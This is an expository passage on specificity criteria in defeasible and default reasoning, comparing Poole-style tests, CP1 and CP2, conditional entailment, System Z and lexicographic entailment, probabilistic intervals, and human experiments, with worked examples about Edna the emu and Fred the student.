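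Paths store test sets compactly. The argument with ten conditions has 1,024 activation sets but only ten paths, each with two statements. According to Wirth and Stolzenburg, comparing two trees takes at most on the order of n³ steps, where n is the total number of nodes in both trees.

The full test can involve many pairs of trees, because for every pruned derivation of A's conclusion, some pruned derivation of B's conclusion must pass the comparison. If ten intermediate claims each have two derivations, the whole argument has 1,024 derivations, and the total running time is again exponential. The running time is polynomial when every rule has a single condition and there are no strict rules apart from the facts. Each derivation is then a chain without branches, and the comparison takes one subset test.

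Stolzenburg and colleagues prove that if A passes the path test against B, then A is more specific than B under P2. The reverse holds only if the program has no strict rules apart from facts, because each argument then has exactly one derivation. Their counterexample has the facts a and c:

- The argument for x uses the defaults "c gives b" and "a and b give x".
- The argument for ¬x uses the defaults "a gives d" and "c and d give ¬x".
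- A strict rule says that b and d give ¬x.

| Derivation | Paths |
|---|---|
| x | {a} and {b, c} |
| ¬x by the default | {c} and {a, d} |
| ¬x by the strict rule, after pruning | {b} and {a, d} |

The argument for x has two minimal non-trivial activation sets, {a, c} and {a, b}. Both also activate the argument for ¬x, the first through the default and the second through the strict rule. Since {c, d} activates only the argument for ¬x, the argument for x is strictly more specific under P2. But it fails the path test, because neither {c} nor {b} contains a path from the derivation of x. The path test requires one derivation of ¬x that works for every test set, but here different test sets need different derivations. A DeLP system that relied on the path test would treat a proper defeater as a blocking one.

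### An earlier implementation

Loui and colleagues' 1992 implementation, which led them to revise Poole's concept, was relatively efficient because of their corrected lemma about pruning the search. They considered it a usable system for representing knowledge with a first-order language and defeasible reasoning. They recommended it for multiple inheritance, where an individual belongs to several classes with different typical properties. It was also useful for planning, although the underlying search for plans limited it.

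### What CP1 saves

CP1 needs no pruning. Its test sets contain only statements that follow from the facts and strict rules, so a default outside both arguments cannot add a test set. In the football example, the only such statements are the facts about rain, January and illness, which give 8 test sets. P2 has 8 derivable statements and therefore 256 test sets. The number of test sets under CP1 still grows exponentially, but with the number of statements that follow from the facts and strict rules instead of the number of derivable statements.

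The path test does not carry over to CP1, even without strict rules. Wirth and Stolzenburg show this with an abstract example that one can read as a story about Ana, a nurse who works nights. By default, nurses who work nights are tired, and tired people drink coffee. Also by default, nurses are health-conscious, and health-conscious people do not drink coffee.

Under CP1, the argument that Ana drinks coffee is strictly more specific, because it needs both "nurse" and "works nights", while the opposing argument needs only "nurse". The path test cannot rank the two arguments, because no path in one contains a path in the other. Every path in the first argument contains "tired", and the only path in the second contains "health-conscious". The test fails this way whenever two arguments share no intermediate claims.

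### Stopping at what is certain

Wirth and Stolzenburg introduced CP2 as a step towards a relation that is easier to compute. It uses immediate activation sets, which are found by tracing a derivation back from its conclusion. The trace stops on each branch at the first statement in T₀, the set of statements that follow from the facts and strict rules. That statement goes into the immediate activation set if and only if the trace has already passed through a default on that branch.

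Each derivation produces one immediate activation set. Under CP1, {Edna is a bird} and {Edna is an emu} both activate the argument that Edna flies, but only the first is immediate. The search stops at "Edna is a bird" because that already follows from the facts and strict rules.

A = ⟨D1, g1⟩ is more specific than B = ⟨D2, g2⟩ under CP2 if either:

1. g1 is in T₀, or
2. g2 is not in T₀, and from every immediate activation set for A, the strict rules yield all the members of some immediate activation set for B.

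The emu argument has the immediate set {Edna is an emu}. Applying the strict rule to this set yields {Edna is a bird}, the immediate set for the bird argument. No rule derives "emu" from "bird", so the emu argument is strictly more specific. If the definition required the two arguments to share an immediate set, they would be incomparable.

CP2 is transitive because if the strict rules lead from a set for A to a set for B, and from that set to a set for C, they also lead from the set for A to the set for C. Like CP1, CP2 does not use defaults outside the two arguments, so it needs no pruning.

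The two relations can disagree about arguments that contain unnecessary defaults. Suppose "Fred is an adult" becomes a fact, but the chain argument for his having a job keeps the default "students are adults". CP1 prefers the direct argument. CP2 finds the two arguments incomparable because its search stops at "adult". CP1 gives the same result as CP2 if the unnecessary default is removed first, while CP2's result is the same with or without it. Wirth and Stolzenburg found no other difference in their examples, although neither relation contains the other.

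An argument can still have several immediate activation sets. In another of their examples, the facts are b, c and d. One argument needs b and either c or d, because two strict rules lead to the same intermediate claim. The opposing argument needs b and d, so it is strictly more specific under both CP1 and CP2. A program that stored only the derivation through c for the first argument would fail to detect that {b, d} activates both arguments, and would classify them as incomparable. Storing only one derivation per argument to save time can therefore produce wrong results.

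### Rules with variables

When rules contain variables and functions, a comparison may never finish. For example, the rule that an emu's mother is an emu leads from the emu Edna to her mother, her grandmother and so on without end. Stolzenburg and colleagues exclude functions such as "the mother of", so their programs have finitely many instances and one can in principle test them all.

If functions are allowed, a search can eventually confirm that a statement follows from the facts and strict rules, but it may run forever if the statement does not follow. Computing CP2 requires an answer in both cases, because an immediate activation set must not lie below a statement that is already certain. When Wirth and Stolzenburg sketched a backward search for immediate activation sets, they found that even a procedure that gave this answer would not solve the whole problem.

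Wirth and Stolzenburg's procedure can miss a set when the query asks who flies without naming anyone. The default about birds leads from "y flies" to "y is a bird". This does not follow for every y, so the search continues to "y is an emu", which matches the fact that Edna is an emu. That match sets y to Edna, but "Edna is a bird" was already certain, so the search should have stopped one step earlier. The procedure has missed the immediate set {Edna is a bird}, and it prints "breach" as a warning. If the definition were changed to accept the sets that the procedure finds, {Edna is an emu} could become the only set for both arguments, and they would tie. Wirth and Stolzenburg reject this as absurd.

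They knew of no general procedure for deciding any of P1, P2, P3, CP1 or CP2. For CP2, they could not even find a procedure that always confirms a preference when it holds, or one that always rules it out when it doesn't.

Their practical solution is to settle for a finite part of the problem:

1. Run a theorem prover for a fixed time and collect the derivations it finds.
2. Keep only the facts and the rule instances that appear in these derivations, and treat them as the whole program.
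3. Compute T₀ for this smaller program, then find the immediate activation sets and compare the arguments with CP2.

The rule instances no longer contain variables that the search could fill in, so "breach" cannot occur. The search always ends if it abandons any path on which a statement repeats. In the worst case it takes on the order of mⁿ steps, where n is the number of different rule conclusions and m is the largest total number of conditions in the rules for any one conclusion. With 20 conclusions and m = 3, that is about 3.5 billion steps.

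Wirth and Stolzenburg expect the worst case to be rare. Their Prolog program ranked all the minimal arguments in a collection covering every example in their article without a noticeable delay. But those examples are tiny, so the test is little evidence of how the program would perform on large knowledge bases.

The method guarantees the right answer only if the original program has finitely many instances and the restricted one includes them all. Otherwise, a missing derivation can change the result. Suppose the facts include both "Edna is an emu" and "Edna is a bird". The prover may use the second fact to derive directly that Edna flies, then run out of time before it uses the strict rule "emus are birds". The smaller program then lacks that rule, so nothing connects "emu" to "bird", and the emu argument is no longer preferred. The redundant fact has changed the outcome, much as a redundant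 link did in the example of Clyde the elephant.

A programmer can avoid most of the work of computing specificity by stating priorities explicitly. Defeasible logic uses such priorities instead of implicit specificity, and *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that inference without variables then takes time proportional to the size of the rule set.

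## How does conditional entailment get priorities from the defaults themselves?

Conditional entailment, which Geffner and Pearl introduced in *Conditional Entailment* (1992), derives priorities from the defaults and strict rules alone, so nobody has to state them. It ranks individual defaults instead of whole arguments. The ranking is therefore the same whether the case is about Edna or another bird.

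### Two readings of a default

Geffner and Pearl distinguish two ways to interpret a default. On the extensional reading, "birds fly" is an instruction for extending your beliefs: if you believe that Tweety is a bird, and nothing you believe rules out that she flies, add the belief that she flies. Reiter's default logic works this way. On the conditional reading, "birds fly" is itself a belief that holds in a particular context: if all you know about Tweety is that she is a bird, she flies.

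| What we know | Extensional reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Edna is an emu | She may or may not fly | She does not fly |
| Tweety is a red bird | She flies | No conclusion |

The conditional reading handles Edna correctly because "emu" is exactly the context of the default that emus do not fly. The strict rule adds that she is a bird, but this was already implied, so the context has not changed. Under the extensional reading, we can apply either default first, and whichever we apply blocks the other.

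The extensional reading handles the red bird better than the conditional reading does. Being red contradicts nothing, so on the extensional reading we can still conclude that Tweety flies. On the conditional reading we can't, because "birds fly" covers only the context "bird", and no rule covers the context "red bird". This is the irrelevance problem. Rintanen, in *On Specificity in Default Logic*, notes that an irrelevant premise cancels most useful conclusions in logics of this kind. For example, they can establish that a penguin does not fly, but not that a black penguin doesn't.

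### Probabilities near one

The conditional reading of defaults comes partly from probability. *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* explains that Pearl built on work by Ernest Adams in which "birds fly" means that the probability of flying, given that something is a bird, approaches one. A conclusion follows from a set of defaults if its probability must approach one whenever theirs do.

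This explains why red birds are a problem. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 birds fly, and that the ten exceptions are the only red birds. Then 99 percent of birds fly, but no red bird does. With 10,000 birds and the same ten exceptions, 99.9 percent fly. The probability that a bird flies can therefore be arbitrarily close to one even if no red bird flies.

In the limit, the two defaults about students imply "adult students are unemployed." Together, the defaults about Fred also imply that adults are typically not students. The largest possible share of students among adults is 11.25 percent when each default holds in 90 percent of cases, about 1 percent when each holds in 99 percent, and zero in the limit.

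Letting probabilities approach one is an idealization that allows us to combine conclusions freely. If ten conclusions each hold in only 90 percent of cases, there may be no case in which all ten hold. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996) take an intermediate approach that places probabilities on a coarse logarithmic scale and counts only differences in order of magnitude.

Geffner first tried to add irrelevance directly to the probabilistic reading. His *On the Logic of Defaults* (1988) begins with four inference rules that lead from highly likely premises to highly likely conclusions. A fifth rule lets us apply a default when we know only its condition and the general background. A sixth lets us keep applying the default when we learn something new, as long as the new information contributes to no argument against it. "Tweety is red" contributes to no such argument, but "Tweety is an emu" does.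 Conditional entailment gets a similar effect from priorities.

### Which default gives way

A world, in this setting, is an assignment of true or false to every statement. It violates a default if the default's condition is true in it and the conclusion is false. The definition has four parts, given here as Lukasiewicz restates them in *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints*, but for defaults without numbers:

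1. A set of defaults conflicts with a default d if no world obeys the strict rules, violates nothing in the set, and makes both the condition and the conclusion of d true.
2. A priority order is a transitive relation that never ranks a default below itself. It is admissible if every set that conflicts with a default d contains at least one default that ranks below d.
3. One world is better than another if they violate different defaults and, for every default that only the first violates, some higher-ranked default is violated only by the second. A preferred world fits the facts and strict rules, and no other world that fits them is better.
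4. A conclusion follows if it is true in every preferred world under every admissible order.

The second part, which matters most, comes from the conditional reading, on which a default should hold when its condition is all we know. If a set conflicts with d when d's condition is all we know, we cannot keep both d and the whole set, so we must give up at least one member of the set.

The third part uses the extensional reading, in which one world is worse than another only because of the defaults it violates. Facts that no default mentions therefore don't affect the comparison.

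### Edna and the red bird

If we know only that Edna is an emu, the strict rule implies that she is a bird, and "birds fly" then implies that she flies. This conflicts with "emus do not fly", so "birds fly" must rank below it. Knowing only that Edna is a bird creates no conflict, because a bird need not be an emu.

Given that Edna is an emu, a world where she flies violates "emus do not fly", while a world where she does not fly violates only the lower-ranked "birds fly". The second kind of world is better under every admissible order, so Edna does not fly.

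Some worlds with a red bird violate no defaults, and in those worlds the bird flies and is not an emu. All other worlds are worse because they violate at least one default, so we conclude that the red bird flies. A red emu still does not fly, for the same reason that Edna does not.

### The student triangle when every link is a default

Fred's case has no strict rules and three defaults: "students are adults", "adults are employed" and "students are unemployed". We find the admissible orders by looking for conflicts with each default in turn.

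- Suppose only that Fred is a student. "Students are adults" and "adults are employed" together make him employed, so they conflict with "students are unemployed". At least one of them must rank below it.
- With the same supposition, "students are unemployed" and "adults are employed" together imply that he is not an adult, so they conflict with "students are adults". At least one of them must rank below it.
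- Suppose only that Fred is an adult. He may be employed and not a student, which violates nothing. No set conflicts with "adults are employed".

These requirements put "adults are employed" at the bottom. Suppose it did not rank below "students are unemployed". By the first requirement, "students are adults" would then rank below "students are unemployed". By the second, either "adults are employed" or "students are unemployed" would rank below "students are adults". It could not be "students are unemployed", because two defaults cannot each rank below the other. So "adults are employed" would rank below "students are adults", and therefore below "students are unemployed", which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning, with the two student defaults exchanged, shows that "adults are employed" also ranks below "students are adults".

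| World in which Fred is a student | Defaults violated |
|---|---|
| Adult, unemployed | "Adults are employed" |
| Adult, employed | "Students are unemployed" |
| Not an adult, unemployed | "Students are adults" |
| Not an adult, employed | Both defaults about students |

Fred is an unemployed adult. The first world violates only the lowest-priority default, so it is the best under every admissible order. The direct argument also wins under Poole's criterion, but under CP1 the arguments tie.

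CP1 tests arguments using only statements that are certain, whereas conditional entailment derives priorities from what each default requires in its own context. Determining their order requires all three defaults, including "students are adults", which has exceptions.

In conditional entailment, Fred is still unemployed after we learn that he is an adult, because "adults are employed" remains the lowest-priority default. In DeLP, the same fact weakens the direct argument.

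### Why every admissible order counts

The rules often settle only part of the order. In an example adapted from Rintanen, porters are staff by a strict rule. By default, staff do not work on Saturdays, staff do not work on Sundays, and porters work on a Saturday or a Sunday. The two staff defaults together conflict with the porter default, so at least one staff default must rank below the porter default. But the rules do not determine which one, and an order that demotes either one alone is admissible, so using a single such order would be arbitrary.

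Under all the admissible orders, a porter works on exactly one of the two days, as we would want. Now suppose we learn that a certain porter does not work on Sundays. We would expect her to work on Saturdays, but this does not follow by conditional entailment, because some admissible orders demote only the Sunday default and leave the Saturday and porter defaults unranked.

There may also be no admissible order. "Emus run" and "emus do not run" conflict, so each would have to rank below the other. Read literally, the definition then makes every statement follow, since there is no order to check. The specificity criteria treat such a pair as a tie and leave open only whether emus run, whereas someone must repair the rules before using conditional entailment.

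### From worlds to arguments

Geffner and Pearl also gave conditional entailment a proof theory based on interacting arguments. It is sound and complete: it proves all and only the conclusions that follow. They designed it to suit assumption-based truth maintenance systems, programs that track the assumptions behind each conclusion.

The definition of preferred worlds implies how arguments can defeat each other. A set of defaults is a counterargument to an argument if it contradicts the argument's defaults, given the facts and strict rules. Under a given order, an argument defeats its counterarguments if each of them contains a default that ranks below all of the argument's own defaults.

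To see why, suppose that some preferred world W violates one of the winning argument's defaults. From the defaults that W obeys, drop those that rank below every default in the argument. The remaining defaults cannot contradict the argument, because any counterargument would contain a dropped default. Some world W′ therefore obeys both the argument's defaults and the remaining ones. Any default that W′ violates and W obeys must have been dropped, so it ranks below the default in the argument that W violates. W′ is therefore better than W, which contradicts the assumption that W is preferred.

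For Fred, the chain argument contains "adults are employed", which ranks below "students are unemployed", so the direct argument wins. The result depends on the chain's weakest default, not on the number of steps.

Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary for a conclusion to follow. For example, Dick the Republican Quaker is politically motivated whichever side he takes, although neither side's argument defeats the other. A complete proof theory has to cover such arguments jointly.

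Joining winning arguments causes trouble for Poole's criterion but not for conditional entailment. If Fred is unemployed in every preferred world and Edna is flightless in every preferred world, then both are true in every preferred world. The comparison also cannot be circular, because a priority order is transitive by definition.

### System Z and inherited properties

Pearl's System Z, published in 1990, also derives priorities from the rules, but it produces a single ranking. The first layer contains every default that can apply in some world that violates no defaults. Removing these and repeating the test on the remaining defaults gives the second layer, and so on. A world is as bad as the highest layer containing a default it violates.

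If "birds have legs" is added to Edna's rules, it goes into the first layer with "birds fly", and "emus do not fly" goes into the second. Every world in which Edna is an emu violates at least one default, and the best ones violate only defaults in the first layer. In one of these she is flightless and has legs, and in another she is flightless and has none. The second world violates two defaults instead of one, but both are in the first layer, so System Z ranks the two worlds equally and cannot conclude that Edna has legs. Rintanen describes the general weakness of System Z as allowing a class that is exceptional in one respect to be exceptional in others.

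Conditional entailment avoids this. The legless world violates everything the other one does, and one default more, so it is worse under every order.

Lexicographic entailment, which Daniel Lehmann and others proposed, keeps System Z's layers but counts violations in each layer, starting from the top. Lukasiewicz compares the three systems on examples that include these, in which penguins do not fly:

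| Question | System Z | Lexicographic | Conditional entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds have legs. Does a penguin? | No conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow things are easy to see. Is a yellow penguin? | No conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Things with metal wings fly. Does a penguin with metal wings? | No | No | No conclusion |

Conditional entailment does better on the last row, because the rules do not connect metal wings with penguins and so give no reason to rank one default above the other. System Z and lexicographic entailment put the default about metal wings in the first layer only because nothing conflicts with it, and then treat it as weaker than the default about penguins. Conditional entailment also considers orders in which the default about metal wings is stronger. The two arguments would also be incomparable under Poole's criterion.

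Counting violations also makes the result depend on how the defaults are written. An example in *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) has two defaults for students, that they are typically young and that they typically pay no taxes, and a single default for employees, that they are typically "not young and pay taxes". Under lexicographic entailment, a student with a job is presumed to be young and pay no taxes, because this violates one default rather than two. If we split the employee default in two, the preference disappears. Conditional entailment leaves the student's age and taxes open under either wording.

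One advantage of a single numerical ranking is that degrees of strength are easy to add. *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability* (2013) points out that this is harder in conditional entailment, because its priorities generally leave some defaults unranked.

### Conclusions that get lost

It still follows that Edna has legs because legs are unrelated to flying, but conclusions about related properties can be lost. Suppose that birds typically have wings, winged things typically fly, and emus typically do not fly. The first two defaults together conflict with the third, so at least one of them must rank below it, but it can be either one. Edna is flightless under every admissible order. However, in some preferred worlds she is an exception to "winged things fly", and in others she is an exception to "birds have wings", so it does not follow that she has wings. In DeLP it does follow,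 because no rule supports an argument against her having them.

Rintanen says more generally that conditional entailment "does not support inheritance reasoning". In an inheritance network, a conflict at the end of a path does not normally cast doubt on the earlier steps.

The example of Bob, the snoring professor, raises the same problem. If his three rules are all defaults, no set of them conflicts with another, so none gets priority over the others. One preferred world keeps the rules about removing people from the library and gives up "snorers misbehave". Conditional entailment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Bob is misbehaving, which Prakken thought was beyond dispute.

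Geffner had noticed this pattern in 1988 and called it counterintuitive. To avoid it, he barred arguments from using two defaults with contradictory conclusions when testing whether new information is relevant. The argument against Bob's misbehaving uses such a pair, "misbehaving people may be removed" and "professors may not be removed". According to Schweitzer Online's description of Geffner's 1992 book, one can also extend conditional entailment itself with a causal operator.

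Rintanen raises a different objection, which applies to any priority order that stays fixed from case to case. In the example with the defaults about Edna and Fred, we might learn that Edna is an emu and that, if she flies, Fred is a student. We should still conclude that Edna does not fly. But Rintanen's version of default logic compares outcomes by the defaults they apply. If Edna flew, Fred would be a student and more defaults would apply, so "emus do not fly" has to outrank those extra defaults to prevent that outcome. In the mirror-image case, where Edna is an emu if Fred has a job, "students are unemployed" has to outrank "emus do not fly", so no fixed order can handle both cases.

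Conditional entailment gets this pair right because it compares violated defaults, and making Fred a student can only add violations. However, Rintanen says that one can construct similar counterexamples to it using facts that contain an "or" or an "if". *A Preference-Based Approach to Default Reasoning* (Delgrande, 1994) presents a later system that handles inheritance as well as specificity and irrelevance, and shows that this system subsumes conditional entailment.

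### How hard it is to compute

The order depends only on the general rules, so in principle we could work it out once and reuse it for every case, but conditional entailment involves many orders. To show that a conclusion does not follow, we have to find an admissible order and a preferred world in which the conclusion is false. Checking these also requires a search, since we must rule out every conflicting set that lacks a lower-ranked default, and every better world.

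Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2000) proved in *Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases* that deciding whether a conclusion follows by conditional entailment is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Roughly, this means that the problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step. The problem is easier under the near-one probability reading alone. It is then in co-NP, which means that whenever a conclusion doesn't follow, there is a short counterexample that is easy to check.

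Simpler rules do not make conditional entailment much easier to compute. Suppose each default leads from a list of plain statements to a single statement or its negation, as all the defaults about Edna and Fred do, and the strict rules are similarly simple. The near-one reading and System Z then become tractable, but conditional entailment stays Π₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it harder than Reiter's default logic on such rules. Eiter and Lukasiewicz also found a narrower class of rules on which lexicographic entailment is tractable, but they do not list conditional entailment among the tractable systems for that class. These are worst-case results, and for a handful of defaults one can find the priorities by hand, as with Fred.

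### Bounds instead of "typically"

Lukasiewicz extends conditional entailment to defaults with probability intervals, such as "generally, a bird flies with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95". The definitions have the same form, but probability distributions over worlds replace single worlds. A distribution violates a default if the default's condition has a positive probability and the conditional probability of its conclusion lies outside the stated interval. If every interval requires a probability of exactly one, the result is ordinary conditional entailment.

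Suppose all penguins are birds, at least 95 percent of birds have legs, between 90 and 95 percent of birds fly, and at most 5 percent of penguins fly. For a penguin, the default about penguins flying overrides the one about birds flying, so the probability that it flies is at most 0.05, while the probability that it has legs is still at least 0.95. If there is also a default that things with metal wings fly with a probability of at least 0.95, the probability that a penguin with metal wings flies can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so no conclusion follows about whether it flies.

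A more specific default does not always override a general one. If birds chirp with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and magpies with a probability of at most 0.99, then a magpie chirps with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. The default about magpies is more specific, but it only rules out probabilities above 0.99. This is compatible with the default about birds, so both apply.

The method also accepts uncertain facts. Suppose Tweety is a bird with a probability of at least 0.9 and a penguin with a probability of at least 0.1. The probability that she is a flightless penguin is then at least 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so she flies with a probability of at most 0.905. Flightless birds can make up at most a tenth of the probability that she is a bird, so that probability must be at least 0.095 / 0.1 = 0.95. She therefore flies with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Lukasiewicz reports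 the rounded interval from 0.86 to 0.91.

If the probability that Tweety is a penguin is instead at least 0.9, the probability that Tweety is a flightless penguin is at least 0.855. This is incompatible with at least 90 percent of birds flying, so the default about birds is overridden, and Tweety flies with a probability of at most 0.145.

The bound of 0.95 for a penguin having legs depends on the presumption that penguins are ordinary birds in every respect that the rules do not make exceptional. It does not follow from the statistics alone, because 95 percent of birds could have legs even if no penguin did.

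## Why prefer the more specific argument, and what else could decide?

All the criteria so far prefer the default about emus to the default about birds. The usual justification is that a conclusion should take account of everything one knows. Every emu is a bird, so the emus that are birds are simply the emus, and

P(flies | emu and bird) = P(flies | emu).

Only the rule about emus therefore takes into account both that Edna is a bird and that she is an emu.

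Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, also justify specificity without numbers. They require only that a default hold when its condition is all we know, as the conditional reading of defaults does. For Edna, this requirement is enough to favour the default about emus.

### When neither class contains the other

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had given similar advice about probabilities in 1949. He said that the chance of something in an individual case should be estimated from the narrowest class that contains the case and has suitable statistics.

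One difficulty is that narrow classes are too easy to invent. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, Eric has jaundice, and 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. But Eric also belongs to a narrower class, made up of himself and all the jaundiced patients without hepatitis, and almost nobody in that class has hepatitis. Henry Kyburg and John Pollock tried to exclude classes defined with an "or", much as one has to exclude disjunctions from Poole's test facts. But this can discard useful information. For example, Tay-Sachs disease occurs almost only in two populations, and a doctor may have a statistic only for the two combined.

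A more common difficulty is that neither class contains the other. Suppose a man has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. We know that 15 percent of people with high cholesterol and 9 percent of heavy smokers develop heart disease, but we have no figure for people with both characteristics. Here are two towns that fit what we know:

| Group | People | Heart disease, town A | Heart disease, town B |
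|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 150 (15%) |
| Heavy smokers | 1,000 | 90 (9%) | 90 (9%) |
| Both | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0 (0%) |

The man belongs in the last row, and the first two rows do not determine that row's probability. Kyburg's system gives only the range 0 to 1. Bacchus and colleagues think a reasoner who has to act needs more than that. Their method treats every possible world that fits the available information as equally likely, which lets them combine the figures from the first two rows. Specificity criteria have no figures to combine, so they leave such arguments incomparable, as in the case of Dick, the Republican Quaker.

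The probabilistic justification also assumes that defaults describe frequencies. Delgrande argues in *What's in a Default?* that most formal systems for defaults do not support that reading. He also rejects reading "birds fly" as a claim that all but an infinitesimal share of birds fly, since plenty of birds don't. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) point out in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* that "Canadians are right-handed" is false as a general statement, although most Canadians are right-handed. These objections do not apply to the version without numbers, because it does not mention frequencies.

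### Do people reason this way?

Supporters of specificity often appeal to intuition. Wirth and Stolzenburg call it a "proven intuitive human concept" and hope that definitions closer to human intuition will also be easier to compute. In *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default*, Pelletier and Elio (1997) observed that artificial intelligence researchers justified their work by pointing to people's skill at default reasoning, but used no data about that skill.

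In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, Elio and Pelletier (1993) gave 80 psychology students four problems from a list that Vladimir Lifschitz had compiled for testing formal systems. In the simplest, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and A is not on the table. The accepted answer is that B is on the table, because A's being an exception doesn't affect B. The students read everyday versions of the problems, such as one about electric drills, and could answer "can't tell".

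They gave the accepted answer 58.5 percent of the time. The share was 76 percent when they were told only that the first object was not in its usual place, and 45 percent when they were also told where it was and some things the two objects had in common. In another problem, each object was an exception to one of two defaults, and students answering for themselves gave the accepted answer only 44 percent of the time. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people expect something atypical in one respect to be atypical in others. Critics of System Z consider it a weakness that the system leaves this possibility open.

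These four problems test whether people ignore irrelevant exceptions, not whether they prefer specific rules. In pilot work on class hierarchies, the students were told that animals normally do not fly, birds normally do, and ostriches normally do not. About 90 percent concluded that birds other than ostriches fly. When the problem also mentioned that bats fly, only 53 percent did. When asked about Republican Quakers, half the students gave a definite answer, and those answers were split evenly between "hawk" and "pacifist".

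*On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems* (Ford, 2005) describes a more direct test that Ford and Billington carried out in 2000. They used invented plants and animals so that people could not rely on what they already knew, such as that penguins do not fly. One of their problems had the same structure as a puzzle about Hermann, a native speaker of Pennsylvania Dutch. All native speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch are native speakers of German, and native speakers of German are usually not born in the United States. But native speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch are usually born in Pennsylvania, and so in the United States.

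| Problem | Students who gave the expected answer |
|---|---|
| A strict rule followed by a default, no conflict | 19 of 19 |
| Two defaults in a row, no conflict | 17 of 19 |
| Same structure as Edna, one study | 7 of 19 |
| Same structure as Edna, another study | 2 of 12 |
| Same structure as Hermann | 6 of 19 |

Students willingly applied defaults until two defaults conflicted. Some then refused to choose, some counted paths (including nonexistent ones), and some preferred whichever argument contained the word "all".

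According to Ford, even the students who gave the expected answer showed no sign of using specificity. They had instead noticed a difference in what she calls logical strength. If all emus are birds and birds usually fly, it is still possible that no emu flies, because many birds are not emus. "Emus usually do not fly" is stronger because it directly states that most emus do not fly. In later work, 4 of 17 undergraduates and 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics correctly answered two questions that tested whether they noticed such differences. Those who answered both correctly mostly resolved conflicts by logical strength.

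Logical strength can also decide cases that specificity cannot. Suppose that something is both an A and a D. As are usually Bs, Bs are usually Cs, and Ds are usually not Cs, but nothing connects D to A or B. The argument from A that the thing is a C and the argument from D that it is not are incomparable under every specificity criterion. People who reason by logical strength conclude that it is not a C, because As can usually be Bs, and Bs usually Cs, without any A being a C. Ford (2005), in *Human nonmonotonic reasoning*, considers such conclusions rational.

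The samples were small and the problems artificial. Ford does not conclude that the specificity answers are wrong, since many students who rejected them did so for bad reasons. But the results undermine any attempt to defend a criterion by appealing to what people find obvious. When Wirth and Stolzenburg disagree with their critics about whether the two arguments about Fred's job should tie, neither side can assume that most people would share its view. Such intuitions have guided much of the research. Delgrande describes the usual method as "test-and-refine", in which researchers propose a system, find an example it gets wrong, and modify it.

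Experts also disagree about some patterns of default reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models, since superseded, on 20 such patterns and scored their answers against expert judgements in the literature. The best models scored about 96 percent on the patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken regard as uncontroversial. Those patterns include the penguin example and contraposition, although Roos and Prakken reject contraposition. They do not include the student example, where the link between the classes is itself a default.

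### Last links and weakest links

Priorities written by hand can be based on anything, and *Transforming Prioritized Defaults and Specificity into Parallel Defaults* (2013) treats specificity as one source of priorities among others. For diagnosis, Neufeld and Poole suggest ranking explanations by likelihood, but would also allow ranking by cost or by the severity of a disease. They require that no explanation rank higher merely because it makes more assumptions.

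ASPIC+ offers two ways to use priorities between individual defaults to rank arguments that contain several. The last-link comparison uses only the last default on each line of reasoning towards the conclusion. The weakest-link comparison uses all the defaults in each argument, along with any uncertain premises. In a common version of both, an argument loses if one of its compared defaults ranks below all of the other argument's compared defaults.

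The last-link and weakest-link comparisons can disagree about Bob, the snoring professor. Suppose the rules rank as follows, from highest to lowest: the library may remove people who misbehave, the library may not remove professors, and snoring is misbehaviour. The last-link comparison uses only the first two rules, and the first ranks higher, so the library may remove Bob. The weakest-link comparison also includes the rule about snoring, which ranks below the rule about professors, so the library may not remove him.

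The weakest-link comparison seems better suited to predictions, because a doubtful step makes everything after it doubtful. In law, one can argue that whether Bob is misbehaving is a separate question, and that only the library's own rules matter once it is settled. Roos notes that legal argument resolves conflicts by looking at the last rules, and argues that this is enough in general. If an earlier step is wrong, one can add a rule that attacks it directly, such as "a professor who snores is not misbehaving". To leave the question open, one can instead add a rule that a professor's snoring is no evidence of misbehaviour.

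Comparing last rules also requires fewer preferences than ranking arguments directly. With n defaults, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of defaults to rank, but up to 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1)/2 pairs of arguments. For ten defaults, that is 45 pairs instead of up to 523,776. However, neither comparison supplies the ranking of the defaults. Specificity could supply it for Edna, whose two arguments contain one default each, and both comparisons would then favour the emu argument.

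### Priorities that depend on the case

Dung and Son object to fixing priorities in advance, even when the priorities are derived from the rules themselves. In their example, students are typically not married, adults typically are, and students are typically young adults. A strict rule makes every young adult an adult. The default about students should override the default about adults because students are typically young adults.

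A student who is an adult but not a young one is an exception to the default that made "student" the more specific description. Dung and Son think we should draw no conclusion about whether she is married. But a priority that depends only on the general rules is the same for her as for any other student.

| What we know | DeLP | Conditional entailment | Dung and Son |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a student | Not married | Not married | Not married |
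| She is a student and a young adult | Undecided | Not married | Not married |
| She is a student and an adult, but not young | Undecided | Not married | No conclusion |

Conditional entailment gives the wrong result in the last row because the default about adults has the lowest priority under every admissible order. DeLP leaves the last row undecided, as Dung and Son want. But it also loses the conclusion in the second row, just as it loses the conclusion about Fred once we learn that he is an adult.

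Statistics support Dung and Son's view of the older student. If 950 of a college's 1,000 students are young and unmarried, then at least 95 percent of the students are young and at least 95 percent are unmarried, whether the other 50 are all married or all single.

Their definition makes the dependence explicit. One default is more specific than another, relative to a set K of defaults, if three things hold:

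1. The strict rules make the two conclusions incompatible.
2. The first default's condition yields the second's condition, using the strict rules and K.
3. The first default's condition does not lead to a contradiction using the strict rules and K.

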